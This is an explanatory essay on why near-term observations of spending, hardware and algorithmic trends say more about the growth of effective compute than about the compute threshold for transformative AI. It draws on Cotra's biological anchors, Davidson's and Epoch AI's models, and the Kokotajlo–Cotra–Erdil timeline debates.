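# Why near-term AI observations say more about input trends than about the compute needed for transformative AI

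## How compute-based models turn inputs and a threshold into a date

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several research groups have tried to forecast its arrival using computing power. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and the largest runs have grown quickly for years. If forecasters can also estimate how large a run transformative AI would require, they can use the growth rate to estimate the date when runs will reach that size.

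In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues for basing forecasts on compute even though training also takes data and ideas. Its argument about data is that developers get the most out of a training run when they enlarge the model and its training data at the same rate. Since compute is proportional to the product of the two, a run with a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the data. Epoch AI also suggests, more tentatively, that better algorithms may themselves depend on compute, because researchers need experiments to find them.

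### The crossing rule

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The largest run as of 2023 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be two orders of magnitude larger.

Three quantities determine how many FLOP go into a training run: how much the developer spends on chips, how many FLOP per second each dollar of chips performs, and how long the training lasts. The efficiency of the algorithms determines how much capability that compute produces. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, Epoch AI cites a halving roughly every nine months, with wide uncertainty. It warns that progress on any one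 narrow test will tend to overstate progress in general.

Effective compute combines these inputs into one number by multiplying physical training compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 algorithms is worth ten with 2020 algorithms. On that assumption, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson uses 2020 as the base year and Epoch AI uses 2023, so the same number of effective FLOP is a larger requirement in Epoch AI's model than in Davidson's.

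The growth of spending, hardware price-performance, training length and algorithmic efficiency makes up the input trends. The compute threshold is the effective compute at which, according to a given model, the milestone arrives. The crossing rule joins the two. The milestone arrives in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per second per dollar × training length × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute threshold

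Davidson and Epoch AI write the left side with three factors instead of four because their "FLOP per dollar" already includes how long a dollar buys the use of a chip.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The growth rates of the separate factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute, and the waiting time becomes a distance divided by a speed:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still to go ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

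Suppose the threshold is six orders of magnitude above today's largest training run. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it reaches the threshold in six years. If it grows threefold a year, it gains only about 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and takes about twelve and a half years. If the forecaster set the threshold two orders of magnitude too high, correcting it brings the date forward by two years in the fast case and a little over four in the slow one, because each order of magnitude takes longer to cover when growth is slower.

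In the actual models, growth rates change over time. Epoch AI, for instance, lets spending on a single training run rise only until it reaches a maximum share of the world economy, somewhere between about 0.01% and 1.5%. The models draw a value for each quantity from a probability distribution, calculate the year in which effective compute passes the threshold, and repeat this many times. The probability of transformative AI by 2040 is the share of draws in which that year is 2040 or earlier. This is the year in which somebody could carry out the training run. Using the resulting AI throughout the economy may take longer, and Davidson lists such lags among the things his model leaves out.

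### Where the thresholds come from

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and took the human brain as her guide. Her main estimates assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. A subjective second, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to her report, is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The training requirement is then

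training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, and KP^α is the number of training examples for a model with P parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Cotra centred P on about 3 × 10¹⁴ and assumed that the number of examples grows somewhat more slowly than the number of parameters, with α around 0.8. H is the horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

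Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, H, for which she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas learning to pick up a complex new skill might take months or years of experience per example. Since H multiplies everything else, a horizon a million times longer makes training a million times more expensive. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that a training run whose tasks each take days to months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

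Cotra therefore split this approach into short, medium and long horizons, and added three other anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The evolution anchor is the computation all animals have performed since the first neurons. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

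| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon (minutes to about two weeks) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon (hours to decades) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Added up from the lowest anchor, the weights reach 50% halfway through the medium-horizon anchor. This puts the central value near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, ignoring the overlap between anchors. Cotra's median date was 2050, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, according to the later retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

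Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements but changed how the period before they are met is modelled. His milestone is AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and his best guess is that this would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He added a lower milestone at 10³² FLOP for AI that could readily perform 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The gap of four orders of magnitude is uncertain, and he allows anything from one to eight. He based the estimate partly on the step from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much compute. He guessed that two more steps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggested about two.

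In a rough version of his calculation with human investment alone, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and crosses the gap in eight years. But AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work also speeds up research on chips and algorithms and gives investors more to spend. His full simulations include that feedback and tend to sample somewhat smaller gaps, and their median is about three years. The threshold and the growth rate are therefore no longer independent inputs in this model, because growth depends partly on how close effective compute is to the threshold.

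Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, starts from a scaling law rather than from the brain. A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. The smaller the error, the more text a judge has to read before telling the model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI supposes that AI would be transformative once a judge needed about as much text as a scientific paper contains, and gives an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Human judges need more text than an ideal statistician would, which lowers the compute requirement. Epoch AI guessed from an internal poll that they need about 53 times as much, and conceded that this may be the most subjective number in the model.

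Working back through the scaling law gives a soft upper bound on the training requirement, since there may be a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people at length. To allow for that, Epoch AI shrank the distribution's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to 5/7 of its original size, so that a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The threshold is still a wide distribution. Combined with Epoch AI's growth assumptions, it gave a median date of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

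GATE, another Epoch AI model, returns to Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement and, like Davidson's model, includes the speed-up from automated research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that GATE's median parameters give a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything.

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model has a nearer milestone and a different sort of threshold. The milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the human coders at a leading AI project and keep it moving as fast as they would without AI. The model's developers think benchmark results are now better evidence about the required compute than comparisons with the brain. They use the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a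 given success rate. They extrapolate its growth and choose the horizon at which coding would be fully automated. The compute threshold is the effective compute at which the extrapolated trend reaches that horizon.

Picking the horizon is largely guesswork. One of the developers wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would need to be a hundred years, which is about ten doublings longer. His median forecast for the Automated Coder was 2030.

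### Evidence and leverage

The claim that observations provide more evidence about the input trends than about the threshold is easy to confuse with the claim that the threshold affects the date more than the input trends do. The second could be false even if the first were true, because the amount of evidence about a quantity doesn't determine how much the date depends on it.

Bayes' rule says that the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the observation is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

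News that chips now deliver more FLOP per dollar is about as likely if the threshold is 10³¹ FLOP as if it is 10³⁸, so it changes the estimated growth rate but barely changes the relative odds of the two thresholds. Some observations are more informative about the threshold. Cotra reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, about what DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with massive economic impact. She ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, the short horizon about 10%, and the rest less than 5% each. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for the lifetime anchor against the long horizon, which would turn odds of 1 to 3 into roughly 1 to 4.

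Halving the distance to the threshold saves as much time as doubling the speed. The threshold therefore matters more only if forecasters are proportionally more uncertain about the distance than about the speed. With Cotra's anchors that looks likely. Measured from a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and ignoring algorithmic progress since 2020, the lifetime anchor is three orders of magnitude away and the evolution anchor sixteen, a ratio of more than five. By comparison, tenfold yearly growth covers a given distance only about twice as fast as threefold growth. Without those two extreme anchors, though, the distances range from six orders of magnitude for the short horizon to thirteen for the long horizon, also a ratio of about two.

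Cotra found that differing intuitions about horizon length seemed to drive much of the disagreement among the people she talked to. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which she released her report, praised it but thought the distribution of required compute should be substantially lower, and worried that algorithmic progress might reduce the requirement faster than she projected. Davidson's model gives a median of 2043, while Cotra's framework gives 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson's date is ten years earlier because the model has a higher ceiling on spending, includes the speed-up from automation, and allows for the chance that developers could reach full automation sooner by running their models on enormous amounts of compute.

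## Where short and long forecasts differ

If two forecasters agree on how fast effective compute is growing but give very different dates, they probably disagree about the compute threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later worked at OpenAI, came to this view after spending months with Cotra's report and its spreadsheet, entering values he found more plausible and seeing how far the date moved. Some changes made little difference, while changing the distribution of training requirements moved the date most. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOM" means order of magnitude, sets aside his other objections and focuses on that distribution.

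His one comparison with an input trend uses the price of compute, which Cotra expected to fall more slowly than it had in the past. Had she assumed the historical pace, her median would have moved from a little after 2050 to about 2045. A plausible change to the training requirement, which the next part explains, would have moved it to about 2040. The input trend therefore shifts the median by about five years, roughly half as much as the change to the training requirement.

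Kokotajlo mostly deferred to Cotra on the growth of compute, though he thought spending might reach a trillion dollars by 2030 and she expected that to take decades. Their input trends therefore agreed partly because he had adopted hers. The shared trends could still be wrong, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra assumed.

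### A trillion times more compute

In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, every computer suddenly becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that really used about 10²³ FLOP, such as AlphaStar and GPT-3, get 10³⁵ instead. He asks how likely it is that somebody builds transformative AI by the end of 2020. That is also the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to build it with 2020 methods, the kind of number Cotra's model takes as an input.

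He offers five examples of what researchers might build:

- A game-playing model the size of a human brain, which learns all 30,000 games in the online store Steam and also learns to predict text, images and video.
- A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3, which splits large tasks into small ones and hands them to copies of itself.
- A simulated world in which intelligence evolves. Cotra put the cost of repeating evolution at 10⁴¹ FLOP, so this search would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Researchers could start with large-brained animals and feed the ones that solve puzzles.
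- Engineering software that simulates designs with a million times more compute and tries a thousand variations of each over a thousand generations.
- A simulated brain, which researchers copy roughly from a scan and complete at random. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so they could try 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo's answer was 90%. He would have said 99% if he had ignored the chance that people who disagreed with him knew something he didn't. Cotra's median requirement is close to 10³⁵ FLOP, so her answer would be about 50%.

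To see how this changes the date, he took someone who answers 80%. He kept the shape of Cotra's distribution below 10³⁵ and scaled it up to hold 80% of the probability instead of 50%, which multiplies every probability in that range by 1.6. The year by which her model gave a 30% chance of transformative AI, a little after 2040, now has a 48% chance. That makes it almost the new median, about ten years before her old one. An answer of 90% multiplies the probabilities by 1.8 and moves the median only slightly earlier, to her old 28% mark.

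Kokotajlo thinks this method understates the change, because it leaves a sudden drop in probability at exactly 10³⁵. Someone who is 80% sure that 10³⁵ is enough should also think 10³⁴ is fairly likely to be enough. Smoothing the drop would move more probability to lower requirements and make the date even earlier.

This argument depends on the examples being convincing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why, if the simulated brain has a good chance of working, nobody had done the same for a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and running 100 generations of 100 simulated worms for a day each would cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that the brain was the least promising of his five examples, though he still gave it better than even odds. He added that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify each connection while a human brain has to learn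 most of its own. Shah pointed out that even if a worm were a hundred times harder, the simulation would cost only $300. He was also doubtful more generally, because engineers rarely design things much better than evolution does, and matching the brain with current technology might take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute.

### From +12 to +6

Nobody in this debate expected developers to have a trillion times more compute soon. Kokotajlo thought they could increase it by about six orders of magnitude by 2030, so a short forecast depends on how probable it is that an increase of that size or smaller would be enough. Three reviewers of his post objected that his examples are not evidence about that range, because he had designed them to use up 10³⁵ FLOP. Showing that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough is no reason to think a millionth of that would be.

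Kokotajlo replied that anyone who becomes convinced that +12 is enough must move probability from higher requirements to lower ones. He would distribute it in proportion to what each lower requirement already had. He compared this to guessing how much steel a local bridge needs when the answer could be anything from a hundred tons to a billion. Learning that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons rules out the top of the range and makes every smaller amount more likely.

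Another commenter answered that sharing probability in proportion can be a mistake. Suppose someone tosses two coins. They score 1 if the first lands heads. Otherwise, they score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Seeing that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3, but the chance of scoring 1 is still 50%, so all the probability from 3 goes to 2. Similarly, a forecaster might think +4 would be enough only if scaling had some surprising effect. Evidence that +12 works without surprises wouldn't make that effect more likely. The commenter concluded that low requirements should gain some probability, but less than their proportional share.

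This objection also affects the ten-year estimate, which relies on sharing the extra probability proportionally. Kokotajlo acknowledged that putting all of it between +9 and +12 wouldn't raise the chance of transformative AI in the near term. He thought that allocation would be odd, since his examples would work almost as well with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

Kokotajlo also objected to the shape of the resulting distribution. A person who gives 80% to +12 but only 20% to +6 puts 60% of the probability between +6 and +12 and 20% above +12. He saw no reason to be so much more confident in +11 than in +13. This argument is weaker against people who give a lower probability at +12. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, gave 65% for +12 and 25% for +6, which leaves 35% above +12 and doesn't require a steep drop there.

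Kokotajlo found Carlsmith's numbers reasonable and guessed that they implied a median requirement near +10, or 3 × 10³³ FLOP. He entered that figure in the online version of Davidson's model, which gave an even chance of a singularity by 2033. Davidson's best guess for the requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP, and his median date was 2043. Lowering the requirement by about two and a half orders of magnitude therefore made the date roughly ten years earlier, although the two dates are for slightly different milestones.

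### When the growth rate differs as well

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski calculated that +12 was about 12 years away if training compute kept growing as it had during the recent boom, and about 75 years away at the older rate of one order of magnitude every six or seven years. Kokotajlo answered that he and Cotra both assumed something like the older rate plus a boost from higher spending. The growth rate therefore played little part in their disagreement, even though it could have moved the date by more than sixty years.

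Other forecasters changed the growth rate too. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with his own settings.

| Setting | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
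| FLOP per subjective second of the model | 10¹⁶ | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Weight on the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 |

Hobbhahn argued that evolution trained the brain under data and energy limits that don't apply to computers, so a machine might need less compute than a brain. He also thought Cotra had left out parts of algorithmic progress, such as better software for running AI chips and AI's help to researchers.

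In a rough calculation using the middle of each range, Hobbhahn's algorithms gain about 0.09 orders of magnitude a year more than Cotra's, or 1.4 over fifteen years. His slower fall in hardware prices offsets about 0.2 of that. The smaller model lowers the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude for the anchors that use it, and by more if it also needs fewer training examples. So faster growth accounts for a substantial part of the sixteen years between the two medians.

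### Cotra and Kokotajlo in 2023

Forecasters sometimes appear to disagree only because they are predicting different things. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka, Cotra and colleagues avoided this by asking all three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40.

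Kokotajlo centred his distribution of training requirements "a few OOMs lower" than Cotra's for two reasons. He trusted comparisons with the human brain less than she did, and less than he once had. He also doubted that AI would need long-horizon training throughout. He suggested that a developer could train a model on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, then on 100 million or fewer tasks that each last a million seconds.

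The short examples, at one subjective second each, add up to 10¹⁴ seconds. The long tasks add another 10¹⁴, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁴. If all 100 trillion examples lasted a million seconds, the total would be 10²⁰ seconds, half a million times more.

Cotra had largely accepted both points. She now preferred to ask how many more half-generation steps, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, transformative AI would take, and she regarded language models plus a lot of engineering as the default route. She still expected it to require more compute than Kokotajlo did, because models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Products had also arrived later than she expected, and those of 2023 were roughly what she had imagined for 2021.

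Kokotajlo didn't believe that an AI equivalent to a very fast OpenAI engineer was ten years and four orders of magnitude of training compute beyond GPT-4, but Cotra thought that estimate was about right.

A gap of a few orders of magnitude in compute can become a gap of many years if growth is about to slow. In 2023 developers could still make training runs much larger by buying more existing chips, which the participants called a compute overhang. Once they had used it up, further growth would depend on building new data centres and chip factories. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave a 25% chance that AI could replace nearly all remote workers by then. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would reach that point before the overhang ran out.

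Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years and by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after that. A requirement four orders of magnitude away would take four years to reach. A requirement six orders of magnitude away would take nearly eleven, because the last two would take almost seven years rather than the two years they would have taken if the fast growth had continued.

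They also disagreed about practical delays. Kokotajlo admitted that he had overestimated how eagerly companies would pursue the fastest route to advanced AI, but he thought such delays added only a few years. Cotra and Erdil thought he was leaving too little room for things to go wrong, and Erdil preferred to allow for this by multiplying his forecasts. Kokotajlo replied that people do underestimate how long plans take, but that this did not justify halving the slope of a well-established trend. His own median combined the two approaches. He could easily picture the milestone arriving in 2025, and he doubled the wait to get 2027.

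The three also disagreed about future algorithmic progress, although they all accepted that better algorithms had been doubling effective compute about once a year. Kokotajlo thought AI engineers could make his own team's research about ten times faster, while Cotra expected a speed-up that large only after companies had spent time reorganising their work around the new systems.

In their summary, Habryka and colleagues judged that the overhang and the practical delays probably explained some of the gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra, but not most of it. That leaves much of the gap to be explained by the threshold, though by the end their probabilities differed fairly little. Evidence three times as likely if Kokotajlo was right as if he was wrong would have been enough to move Cotra from 25% to 50%.

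Kokotajlo later changed his method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and his co-authors estimate the compute needed for the Automated Coder from time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue. They report that people still strongly disagree about how steeply time horizons will rise as effective compute grows, and that this disagreement alone can produce vastly different dates.

### Erdil's doubt about the framework

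Erdil's 40-year estimate came from his uncertainty about Davidson's model. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in thirty years, he would think the model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it was basically right, he expected to agree with Cotra about when AI could replace remote workers. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to human-level AI and defaulted to a much longer wait.

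Erdil's 50% chance that Cotra's framework is wrong can produce a very late median without any unusual view of the threshold. Suppose Cotra's distribution gives an 80% chance of success within 40 years. At half weight, that contributes 40 percentage points. If Erdil gives a 20% chance of success within 40 years when the framework is wrong, that half contributes another 10 points, which puts his median at 40 years. His uncertainty also gives him a long tail, with a one in three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years after 2030 and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

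Cotra thought 50% was too low, because scaling up compute covers many methods, from language-model agents to simulated evolution, and only one of them has to work. She added that AI had become much more capable as compute grew, as one would expect under the framework. Erdil replied that he would expect the same even if scaling never led to human-level AI. If he is right, the progress up to 2023 was about equally likely on both views, so it gave little reason to prefer either.

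He couldn't name a specific flaw in the framework, but he worried that he might have missed one, because he had at first overlooked a problem with the evolution anchor, though correcting it turned out not to matter. He had taken the anchor as a solid upper limit until he realised that it ignored a selection effect: we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. An account of Cotra's method on the blog Cold Takes also allows for large errors in both directions, since some tasks might be impossible to learn by trial and error, and a breakthrough in algorithms might make the massive amount of training unnecessary.

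Erdil did have some view about the threshold. In his median scenario, training runs reached 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years and then ran into limits on supply, and he didn't expect 10³⁰ to be enough for AI to replace people in most jobs. He also imagined a single AI company earning around $30 billion a year by 2033. Anthropic was already earning at an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

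Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, halved his median to about 20 years and gave a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten. He started from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would match the wages of the world's remote workers in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much through software alone. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and he thought the messy parts of a researcher's job would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. In July 2026, Wiblin still listed the gap between cleanly specified tasks and messy ones among the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI.

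To check the 20-year figure, Erdil compared the computing power available for running AI with that of all human brains. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all of them together perform about 10²⁵. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, in 20 years AI would have about ten times as much computing power as all human brains. This is still a forecast of when compute will cross a threshold, but the threshold is for running AI across the whole economy. A single training run could pass Cotra's requirement long before then. The forecast also depends on how efficiently AI uses compute compared with a brain, which Erdil considered unclear.

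## What data on inputs can say about the threshold

Researchers can measure the growth of inputs fairly precisely. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, or 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. This is consistent with annual growth of 3.5-fold in training costs and 1.49-fold in chip performance per dollar, which multiply to about 5.2-fold. But even exact values for these growth rates would give a forecaster no information about whether the compute threshold is 10³¹ or 10³⁸ FLOP.

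### Why the likelihood is flat

Let g be the growth rate of effective compute, θ the threshold, and D the data on inputs. The argument assumes that D depends only on g, so for any given g, D is equally probable whatever θ is. It also assumes that g and θ are independent before the forecaster sees D, so learning θ wouldn't change the forecaster's probabilities for g.

To find how probable the data are under a particular threshold, the forecaster averages over the possible growth rates:

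P(D | θ) = Σ P(D | g) × P(g | θ)

Because of independence, P(g | θ) is just P(g), so

P(D | θ) = Σ P(D | g) × P(g) = P(D)

Data on inputs are equally probable under every threshold, so the likelihood ratio between any two thresholds is 1 and their relative odds stay the same.

Suppose a forecaster thinks effective compute is equally likely to grow by half an order of magnitude a year or by a whole one. A survey of chip sales then gives a result that fast growth would produce 80% of the time and slow growth 20% of the time. The odds of fast growth rise from 1:1 to 4:1. But the probability of this result is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%, whether the threshold is 10³¹ or 10³⁸ FLOP, so the relative odds of the two thresholds don't change.

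The survey still changes the expected date. If six orders of magnitude remain, the wait is 6 years with fast growth and 12 with slow growth, and the survey lowers the expected wait from 9 years to 7.2.

Statisticians call a parameter nonidentified if different values of it imply the same probabilities for everything anyone could observe. In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) give the general result that, for any fixed value of the identified parameter (here, the growth rate), the data don't change beliefs about the nonidentified one (here, the threshold). They add that the data can change those beliefs if the two parameters are dependent in the prior.

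Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, warned that there is no "Bayesian free lunch". A forecaster who starts with a full set of probabilities can always apply Bayes' rule, but their beliefs about some quantities will not change.

Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has this structure, with a compute requirement that comes from a separate estimate. Users can replace that estimate with Cotra's, as Epoch AI points out, without changing the input trends. In such a model, better data on chips and spending do not change the distribution of requirements its developers set.

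### What non-arrival rules out

Data on inputs can rule out some thresholds when combined with the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Leaving delays aside, transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes the threshold and not before. A forecaster should therefore remove the thresholds that compute has already passed and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%.

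Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's 2023 essay on the compute-based framework, centred his own distribution on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. He gave a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is normal, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP. He didn't specify the shape, so the following numbers are only illustrations.

If effective compute reaches 10²⁹ FLOP and transformative AI hasn't arrived, about 16% of the distribution disappears. The new median has half of the remaining 84% above it, which puts it at about 10^32.6. The same calculation at other levels gives:

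| Effective compute reached without transformative AI (FLOP, 2023 algorithms) | Probability ruled out | New median threshold | Orders of magnitude from there to the new median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1% | 10^32.0 | 7.0 |
| 10²⁷ | 5% | 10^32.2 | 5.2 |
| 10²⁹ | 16% | 10^32.6 | 3.6 |
| 10³¹ | 37% | 10^33.4 | 2.4 |
| 10³³ | 63% | 10^34.7 | 1.7 |

As of 2023, the largest training run had used about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the absence of transformative AI was very weak evidence about how much compute it requires. That evidence gets stronger as the largest runs move into the middle of the distribution for required compute. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP raises the median by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude, while going from 10²⁹ to 10³¹ raises it by more than 0.8.

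Even strong evidence of this kind doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining thresholds. If compute passes 10³¹ FLOP without transformative AI, a forecaster who thought a threshold of 10³² FLOP was twice as likely as one of 10³⁶ should still think so.

The cutoff in the table is also too sharp. A company might need time to discover what a given amount of compute can do, and the economy would need more time to change. Barnett defined the requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before transformative AI, and he expected widespread adoption to take longer than a year. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and the delay is two years, reaching 10³¹ FLOP without transformative AI only rules out thresholds below 10²⁹.

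Cotra's correction for AlphaStar, which cost only about $1 million to train, used a gradual cutoff instead, in which the evidence faded steadily from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Applying a fade of the same width, four orders of magnitude, to Barnett's distribution from 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ FLOP removes 6% of the probability instead of 16%. The median then rises only to about 10^32.2 FLOP.

A forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute developers have reached, which depends on algorithmic progress. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To convert this to effective compute with 2023 algorithms, a forecaster must multiply it by the efficiency gain from two years of algorithmic progress.

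By the usual estimate, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which puts Grok 4's training run at about 10^27.7 effective FLOP. If that rate and the fivefold annual growth in training compute continued, the largest runs would reach roughly 2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP by the end of 2026. The 10²⁹ row is therefore a reasonable guide to the present, before allowing for delays.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The second paper measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match capabilities that some model has already reached, which may be easier than making the best models more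 efficient.

If each of these rates applied to the whole threshold distribution, Grok 4's run would count as between 10^27.1 and 10^30.3 effective FLOP, depending on the rate. The fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived would then rule out 5% of Barnett's distribution at the bottom of that range and 28% at the top, giving medians of about 10^32.2 and 10^33.1 respectively. Input data therefore affect the estimated threshold once a forecaster accounts for non-arrival, because they determine how much of the distribution is ruled out.

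### Semi-informative priors

Barnett's distribution expresses a definite view of where the threshold probably is. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe without such a view. He imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only annual updates on the inputs to that research and on whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human.

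In the simplest version, each year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Davidson's central estimate for the first year is 1 in 300. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in (300 + n), so the 64 years of failure up to 2020 reduce it to 1 in 364. This gives about a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Ignoring those failures would give 5.1%.

Davidson concluded that the failure to develop AGI so far isn't strong evidence that it will take much longer. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on an initial belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

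The failures matter less the more firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Davidson measures this firmness in virtual successes, imaginary successes from before the real trials began. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the initial chance is 1 in 100. A hundred failures reduce it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

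Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, instead of as a year. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%, partly because compute was growing quickly enough to produce many trials by then. Here too, growth in inputs affects the date by determining how soon the trials take place.

The result also depends on where the count begins. Measured from a dollar's worth of compute in 1956, the largest training run had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude by the time of GPT-3 without producing AGI. Davidson also considered starting at 10²¹ FLOP, his estimate of the computation a human brain performs in two weeks, on the assumption that developing AGI would take at least that much. From that start, there had been only about two and a half orders of magnitude of growth without AGI by the time of GPT-3. His estimate rose from about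 10% to 15% mainly because he gave this later start half the weight.

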